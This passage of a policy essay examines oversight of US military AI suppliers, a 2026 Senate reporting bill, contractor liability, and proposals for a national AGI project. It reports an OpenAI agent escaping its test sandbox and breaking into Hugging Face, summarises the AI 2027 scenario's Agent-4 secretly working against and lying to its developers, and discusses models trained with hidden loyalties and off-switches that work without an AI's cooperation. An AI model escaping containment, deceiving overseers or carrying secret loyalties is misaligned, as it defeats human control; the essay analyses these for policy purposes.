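Most of these checks cover the department itself. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the department to examine its suppliers more closely. They introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026, and it drew wide attention in October after Vincent (2026) reported on it in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

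Senate bill S. 5601 would cover only suppliers that meet two tests. A supplier must have, or be seeking, defence contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A firm such as Palantir would meet the second test if it built on such a company's model. The secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

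| What the supplier would report | When | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Its security measures, who can reach the model's weights, known incidents, and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted unprompted | With its bid, then certified at least every 90 days | The department |
| An acute risk to national security, such as the theft of weights | Within 72 hours of discovery | The department, which must tell the armed services committees within seven days |
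| A serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model | Within seven days of finding that it is material | The department |

During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. The bill might have made little difference there, because Hugging Face could speak publicly. It would matter more if a model misbehaved on a classified network, where outsiders would not see the incident.

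The bill has gaps. The seven-day period starts only when the supplier decides that a problem is material, so a firm that is slow to decide gets more time. Suppliers would also certify their own information. The bill needs to specify whether the $100 million test counts contract ceilings or money committed. The 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department initially committed only about $2 million to each. If officials counted money committed, those awards alone would not bring any of the four under the rules.

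The bill also deals mainly with espionage, sabotage and models that misbehave. It would give the department a lot of information about its suppliers, but give Congress little about how the department uses what it buys. Somebody would also have to read a new set of certifications every three months.

The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, and there was no sign of further progress by early December. It will expire with the present Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A bill is unlikely to pass on its own, so its best chance would be as part of a larger one.

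### The defence bill and the White House accord

Several legislators have tried to add AI security provisions to the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy. Banks and Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, filed a Senate amendment on collaboration against foreign threats and AI security risks. According to GovInfo, the Senate ordered it to lie on the table, a routine step that lets senators call it up later. In June, a House member proposed an amendment that would have the secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider threats and espionage to "covered artificial intelligence contractors" (House Rules Committee, 2026). Voluntary guidance is much weaker than compulsory reports with deadlines.

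Negotiators from the two chambers had still not settled on a final text in November. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to resolve it at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, and the parties were still far apart on that. But a committee can start an inquiry before the act passes. Both GAO audits described above began as requests in the reports that Senate committees publish with their versions of the bill. Making such a request takes little effort, though an answer can take two years.

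On 29 September 2026, the day Banks and Gillibrand introduced their bill, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI firms. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The accord followed an order in June that invited developers to let the government review their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The government uses classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify. By the end of July, the White House had shown draft standards to the leading companies but not to the public. In August, Defense One described the safety measures under discussion as secret, and lawmakers called the administration's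 strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

Voluntary accords let officials see a model before anyone relies on it, and engineers may speak more freely to a government that is not about to fine them. But a company can leave an accord, and no statute requires it to tell Congress anything. The firms also want to keep their federal contracts, so they have much more reason to cooperate with the White House than with its critics in Congress.

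### How state secrets and trade secrets combine

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, describes two obstacles to oversight. The outer box is national security secrecy, which keeps most people from knowing what an agency does. Inside it is the AI system, whose reasoning even its makers often cannot explain. Someone with a security clearance or a leaked document may still be unable to tell why the system picked one target over another.

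Commercial secrecy adds to the problem. If a journalist requests the accuracy tests of a targeting model under the Freedom of Information Act, the department can refuse because the results are classified. Even if a court orders it to declassify them, the department can still withhold anything the supplier gave it in confidence and normally keeps private. Officials also have a personal reason to be cautious, because publishing a company's trade secrets without authority is a crime.

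Military classification and commercial secrecy can keep even government reviewers from seeing all the evidence. An auditor with a clearance may see the drone video and strike record but have no right to the supplier's training data, while the supplier's engineers know the training data but may not be allowed to see the strike record. In GAO's survey, the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and the Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that goes through the full report.

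Sometimes the department never acquired the information. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that GAO examined five weapon programmes and found that none fully met the department's own rules for planning which technical data and rights to get from suppliers. Even with cleared staff and a subpoena, a committee cannot get a test record from the Pentagon if the Pentagon did not ask the supplier for it.

Even a basic list of the Department of Defense's AI projects is hard to obtain. Other federal agencies file inventories of theirs, but GAO notes that the department is exempt. Its internal inventory has left out classified activities, so its count of 378 may exclude some of the most sensitive systems.

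Deeks thinks that because the public cannot inspect military AI itself, others must do so on its behalf. She considers Congress, inspectors general, courts and the government's own lawyers, as well as less usual checks such as technology companies and allied governments. Anthropic tried to act as such a check and lost its defence business.

### Whether an injured person could sue

A lawsuit can reveal a lot because a court can order both sides to hand over documents. But suing the American government for a military mistake is difficult. Soldiers generally cannot sue it over injuries in service, and the statute that allows negligence claims excludes those arising from wartime combat or from injuries in foreign countries. The contractor is often the only possible defendant, and it has a special defence.

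In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so the water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a defect in design if it meets three conditions:

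1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the government often trades safety against military performance when it chooses a design, and that juries should not second-guess that choice in lawsuits against the supplier. He added that firms would raise their prices to cover damages. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that it was up to Congress to create such a defence for suppliers and that Congress had declined to.

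The first condition is the hardest for the maker of a large AI model to meet. Nobody specified in detail how the model should behave. Its behaviour came from training, most of which the supplier completed for commercial customers before the department became involved. Scalia gave a similar example, in which an official orders a stock helicopter by its model number and its hatch happens to open outwards. The government has not really chosen that kind of hatch. By the same reasoning, an official who buys access to a standard model has not chosen its mistakes.

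A supplier could try to fix this by agreeing to a performance target. Suppose the contract requires software that identifies at least 90 percent of vehicles correctly, and the firm delivers 92 percent. The software will make about 80 mistakes in 1,000 identifications, and one of them may involve a school bus. It meets its specification, which appears to satisfy the second condition, but an accuracy target leaves the design to the firm. Scalia's opinion also mentions an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The maker could obey both that contract and a state's safety rules, so it would have no defence for leaving out a safety feature.

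The defence would be stronger for a model built to order. If officials chose the training data, studied the errors and rejected a safer but slower version, they made the kind of decision the Supreme Court wanted to protect. Many systems fall in between, with a commercial model inside military software that officials helped to design. A court would have to ask which part failed and who chose it.

The third condition should encourage honesty, since a firm that hides a known danger loses its protection. But it covers only dangers the firm knows about, so a firm that never ran a test has nothing to disclose. This matters less for a helicopter hatch, because an engineer can see which way it opens. People mostly find a language model's faults by testing for them, so a department that wants to know about those faults has to require the tests in the contract.

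Secrecy can end a lawsuit before a court rules on the merits. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing several people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued, and the Air Force refused to release the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without showing it even to the judge. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the equipment but described poor maintenance, including missing heat shields meant to protect against an engine fire.

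### Whether cleared overseers are enough

Defenders of secrecy have a good point about AI in particular. If the public knew that an algorithm failed to recognise tanks without turrets, the enemy would know too and could exploit the flaw at once. Speed also has military value. In January Hegseth called it unacceptable that the department worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". On this view the public does not need to see everything, because people with security clearances can check the work on its behalf. The inspector general's auditors did so with Trailblazer and reached much the same conclusion as the programme's critics.

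The argument is sound in principle, but it requires enough cleared people to do the checking. If the three people in the Responsible AI Division had to look at all 378 known projects, each would have 126. With all ten posts filled, each would have about 38. The individual services are supposed to do most of this work themselves, with guidance and tools from the division, but some services told GAO they needed more of both.

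The testing office has a similar problem. Based on GAO's table, it had roughly three programmes for every civilian post before the cut and nearly four afterwards. It would have had almost six if the department had not shortened the oversight list. The department kept the workload from doubling partly by deciding not to oversee 92 programmes. These averages are crude, since some programmes need far more attention than others and the figures leave out military staff, but they are consistent with what the testers told GAO.

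Cleared overseers also need somewhere to take their concerns if officials resist their advice, as the NSA did after the Trailblazer audit. In September 2026 Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, who all sit on committees that deal with defence or intelligence, wrote that recent events made them worry that the government was prioritising AI adoption over governance. Their decision to write a letter suggests that access to secret briefings had not given them enough control.

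There is a case for keeping secret how a system works and where it fails, but not whether anyone independent has tested it, who is responsible for it, or how many people are employed to check such systems. An enemy would gain little from those facts. The department could also fill the seven empty posts, as it has had authority to do since 2023, without losing much speed.

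## Proposals and scenarios for a national AI project

Auditors and committees can currently question both the department that buys an AI model and the separate company that makes it. Since 2024, several writers have predicted, recommended or imagined a national project that would bring the two together. They mostly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match human abilities, and the superintelligence that might follow.

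### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the future of AI. In one part, *The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected fear to spread through Washington around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system had helped a novice make a biological weapon or had hacked into critical systems by itself.

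Aschenbrenner expected the Department of Defense to deal with the AI labs roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. He did not think the army would have to seize the labs. They would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This would keep the contractor model but remove competition between contractors. He noted that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his project would be unusually private for something so dangerous.

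Aschenbrenner presented his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation, but in most of the essay he argues that a national project is the only sane choice. He thought that start-ups could not protect a model's weights from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competing labs would not slow down when safety required it. His prediction could be right even if the recommendation is wrong, and he was not confident that the government would make the safety decisions competently.

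His own account of the atomic bomb gives some reason for doubt. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. In March 1941 the British concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored their report for months, and the full effort began only in December.

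Aschenbrenner also pointed out that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb. He wanted Congress involved this time and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He did not describe how anyone would stop the project if it went wrong, and he left open the question of its checks and balances, which hardly anyone had studied.

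### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI at the top of a list of 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. Congress would establish and fund the programme, and the Pentagon would give it priority.

The commission stressed partnerships with private companies but did not set out a particular investment strategy. The comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore leaves ownership unclear. The wartime government owned plants such as Y-12, whereas in a partnership the companies might own both the computers and the models.

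Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that could expect work from almost any large government AI programme. He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That is a reason to care about AGI, but the case for racing also depends heavily on whether a rival is racing too. In Lem's "Golem XIV", the Pentagon never establishes that it has such a rival. China certainly has capable AI companies, but that doesn't show that its government was pursuing AGI in 2024 with anything like the urgency of a Manhattan Project.

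Congress has not created the programme, although it did order the Futures Steering Committee's study of advanced AI.

### AI 2027 and its committee

AI 2027, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They tried to predict events accurately, and they recommend neither of the scenario's two endings.

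In the story, OpenBrain shows the government a powerful new model in February 2027. An official raises the possibility of nationalising the company, but the president's advisers are technology executives, who say this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense. Chinese spies steal the model soon afterwards. In May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who worry about AI safety, fearing they might talk to outsiders.

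By September, AI systems are doing nearly all of OpenBrain's research. The company's researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when employees protest. Instead, it expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, who must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese company is only two months behind.

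In the hopeful ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Outside researchers help expose Agent-4's lies, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five competitors and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and its AI eventually kills everyone.

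| | Who decides | Who builds | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Officials in a government chain of command | Merged private labs and cloud companies | Congress, by refusing money |
| The commission's proposal | Congress, then the executive branch | Private companies in partnership with the government | Congress, by refusing money |
| AI 2027 | A committee of company leaders and officials | OpenBrain, and increasingly its own AI systems | A majority of the committee |

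If one member had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie. The committee also depends for its evidence on OpenBrain's staff, who can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing, so the principal–agent problem now extends to the AI itself. Even the hopeful ending is not very democratic. Superintelligent AI obeys the committee, which gives between ten and twenty people "power over the fate of humanity", according to AI 2027's summary. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, which protects members from plots by their colleagues but does little to protect people outside the committee.

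### The forecasts so far

Dubach (2026) judges in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, as of 21 May 2026, most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of his political predictions had not come true and were not on course. The labs had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI. Dubach treats this verdict as provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

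Aschenbrenner expected the government to bring the labs together, but in 2026 the Department of Defense pushed Anthropic out over two contract terms. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act concerned the terms for one company's model, not merging the labs.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected the Department of Defense to begin expanding its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, but to make slow progress because of bureaucracy and its purchasing rules. The department signed its four prototype agreements in mid-2025, more than a year earlier. Their forecast of slow progress was good, given how little the department spent at first and how long ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil.

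Some dangerous abilities also appeared slightly earlier than in the scenario, where OpenBrain finds in January 2027 that its model might be able to escape, hack into servers and copy itself. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had already escaped and hacked into servers, although nothing suggests that it could have survived there by itself.

The scenario was less accurate about competition. In it, OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind, but at the start of 2026 several companies were contending for the lead, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges. A president setting up a national project can fairly easily choose one dominant company as a partner and give it the others' computers, but if three companies are level, the two not chosen have a much stronger case for resisting.

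When the authors published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were already later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when AI will outperform the best human programmers. The committee of October 2027 should therefore not be read as their current prediction.

### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) carefully compares a merged project with several competing ones. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, wrote the paper to explore the question and called it a rough note.

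A merger should reduce racing between Western companies, since a lab has less reason to skip safety tests when nobody can overtake it. But teams inside a single project can also race, and regulation might slow separate companies down without a merger. Competition also has some good effects, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and a company may publish safety research to look more responsible than the others.

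A national project could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. If the United States were six months ahead, it could pause for almost six months to deal with a safety problem and still finish first. Combining all the American computers might double the lead to a year, which would leave more time for caution. But if China responded by merging its own projects and gained eight months, the American lead would shrink to four months. Pausing might also be harder, whatever the lead, if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China.

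Security is the strongest argument for merging the labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) contends that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate labs. The evidence of spying is a clearer argument for better security than for a single owner, because the government could protect several companies or require them to protect themselves.

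Forethought is most worried about concentration of power. If there were only one project, nobody outside it would have comparable technology or the expertise to expose what it was doing, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would probably also be closer to the president, who can supervise one project more closely than five. The project's founders could write rules against abuse, but without competitors it could drop them more easily than a company that would lose customers for doing so.

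Forethought's best guess was that merging AI projects would be "probably net bad", though it was very uncertain. The judgement depends partly on how likely AI seems to escape human control. Forethought put the chance of such a catastrophe below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent might reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

The Anthropic dispute complicates this argument. Because there were several labs, Anthropic could refuse the department's terms in public, and the department could replace it within hours. Competition between labs makes abuse harder to hide, but it also lets a determined customer choose the supplier that objects least.

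Some people think the debate is pointless because a merger is inevitable. One argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought answers that higher costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If a project costs $100 billion and the market for AGI is worth $250 billion, two projects could each earn $125 billion and make a profit.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every technology that materially changed the balance of state power. Even if this is true, a government can have that authority without merging the suppliers. For example, the United States decides who may buy a stealth fighter, but private companies build it.

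In one intermediate design, suggested by Forethought, a central project would only train and test basic models, which many companies would then adapt and sell. In another, separate labs would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project shared between governments, but the researchers do not currently plan to continue that work.

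### Coups without soldiers

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this protection, because a leader who controlled machines that could do the work of soldiers and civil servants would no longer need the cooperation of many people. The paper also recommends ways to reduce the danger.

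It describes three ways control could become too narrow. An institution's leader could openly make its AI workforce loyal to him. Someone inside a lab could secretly train a model to serve him, and then have that model build the same loyalty into its successors. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

The open method does not require a conspiracy at first. In one of Forethought's examples, a country rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state argues that the commander-in-chief's orders must come first. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which prevails when they conflict. Some robots will then follow an illegal order. Human soldiers might also follow it, but each decides individually, whereas thousands of copies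 of one model will tend to respond the same way.

All this requires AI far more advanced than what existed when Forethought published the paper, and armies that have handed much of their fighting to it. Nothing in the public record of Maven comes close to that. Still, Probasco's comparison of a small targeting cell with the far larger one of 2003 illustrates how automation can reduce the number of people whose agreement a commander needs.

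Several of the proposed safeguards concern what governments buy and on what terms:

- Armed forces should buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, and those suppliers should use models from different labs. Three drone makers offer little protection if one lab's model designed all their drones.
- No single person should command enough of the machines to seize power. Orders could pass through human officers at each level, or large groups of machines could require approval from several people.
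- Contracts should require models to obey the law, and independent teams should test them in many situations and look for hidden loyalties.
- Autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch that works even if the AI does not cooperate.

Using several suppliers is a sound but incomplete safeguard. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene, so dividing the machines among five suppliers helps only if the other four suppliers' machines can intervene. The Pentagon's classified networks already have models from several labs, but in Maven they all reach users through Palantir's software. A hidden fault in that software could affect every user, however many models it offers.

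The off-switch has a similar problem, because whoever controls it could disarm the forces that would resist a coup. It would need shared control too, and an enemy would try hard to find it.

Events have weakened contracts as a safeguard. Forethought argued that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. That is legally correct, but the Anthropic case showed that the government can exclude a supplier that refuses to change them. The D.C. Circuit also counted trained refusals as manipulation, so a company that trained its model to refuse an illegal order to arrest legislators might want clearer protection than the ruling gives. The department's "any lawful use" standard would not cover such an order, but somebody would have to decide quickly that the order was illegal.

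Rules passed by a legislature would be harder for a secretary of defence to bargain away. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that legislatures set rules for how governments buy and use AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that a state creating a single project partner with private companies rather than fully nationalise them, and that courts, legislative committees and preferably allies supervise the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also assumes a government-controlled project and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous.

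A leader could remove many of these protections on the way to power. Forethought replies that many people seize power only when it is easy, so making it harder would still prevent some attempts. That is plausible, but the protections would do least to stop the most determined people.

### Too slow, too provocative or unnecessary

Many of the people who expect a state project also expect it to be slow. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be late and clumsy, and Forethought lists bureaucracy among the things that could cancel out the benefit of pooling computing power. The Pentagon's record with commercial models supports this expectation. Slowness is a serious objection for someone who wants to beat China, but it could be an argument in favour for someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to control, provided that China does not take the lead.

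A second objection is that the project would provoke the race it was meant to win. The Manhattan Project stayed largely secret, but a programme with trillions of dollars from Congress and enormous data centres could not, so China would have years to respond. Defenders can answer that China will race anyway. In the scenario AI 2027, the Chinese government starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026, well before the United States does. But this is one group's guess about Beijing, and a public American crash programme would make it more likely to come true.

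The simplest objection to a national project is that companies are already doing the work. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of American economic output at their peak, or about $100 billion a year today. Investors had committed roughly that much annually to Stargate, a single private data-centre project. Funding is therefore a weak reason for a state programme, but private investment does not resolve the arguments about spies or about who should command a superintelligence.

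Recent events suggest that officials can exert considerable control without owning anything. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block all access to its Mythos and Fable models, and later let it restore access. OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) examines export controls as another way for a government to decide who may use its companies' models. Voluntary arrangements such as the September accord are weaker, since a company can leave them.

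### Public ownership, in whole or in part

In 2026 politicians and executives began discussing whether the public should own part of AI companies, mostly as a way to share the profits. In June Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to give the public half ownership of the largest ones. His *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the bill as a way to take decisions about AI away from a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs".

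Under the proposed American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a company whose annual AI sales reached $200 million would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of its shares to a public fund. Firms with other businesses would first have to separate their AI operations, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Quartz (2026) reported that the commissioners would use the fund's votes to oppose corporate decisions they considered harmful to ordinary Americans. With half the votes, the commission could block an ordinary shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone.

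Policy analysts told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. Sanders hopes the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would cost roughly $340 billion a year, or about 5 percent of the fund's estimated $7 trillion. Companies that spend most of their income on new data centres could not easily pay that much in dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares and gradually lose its voting power.

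President Trump was interested in a milder version of public ownership. Senior officials had held early talks with AI companies about the government taking shares, and Trump said the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people*. His administration had already taken 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and the stake's value had grown about fivefold by June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported giving the public a stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash.

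OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that the government receive a 5 percent stake in each leading lab, including OpenAI's competitors. Engadget reported that this would need approval from Congress. Altman had said in March that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. A 5 percent stake would fall far short of such a project, since it would give the government a share of the profits but very little say in how a lab trains its models.

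Others argue for full government control or none. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) responds to such calls by arguing that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands for central control. That pattern is a reason to be suspicious of these demands, but the government kept control of nuclear weapons, and few people now think it should have left them to the market.

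Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun, through subsidies, military contracts, export controls and small shareholdings. He favours limited government stakes without voting rights. His definition of nationalisation is so broad that it would count IBM as partly nationalised when it built computers for SAGE. He is right, though, that a state can become deeply involved in a company without announcing a takeover.

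Partial ownership would also give the government a new conflict of interest. If the public fund held half of OpenAI, it would gain when the Pentagon overpaid for the company's models and lose when testers delayed them. Having separate bodies manage the contracts and the shares might help, but the president would have both nominated the fund's commissioners and appointed the secretary of defence.
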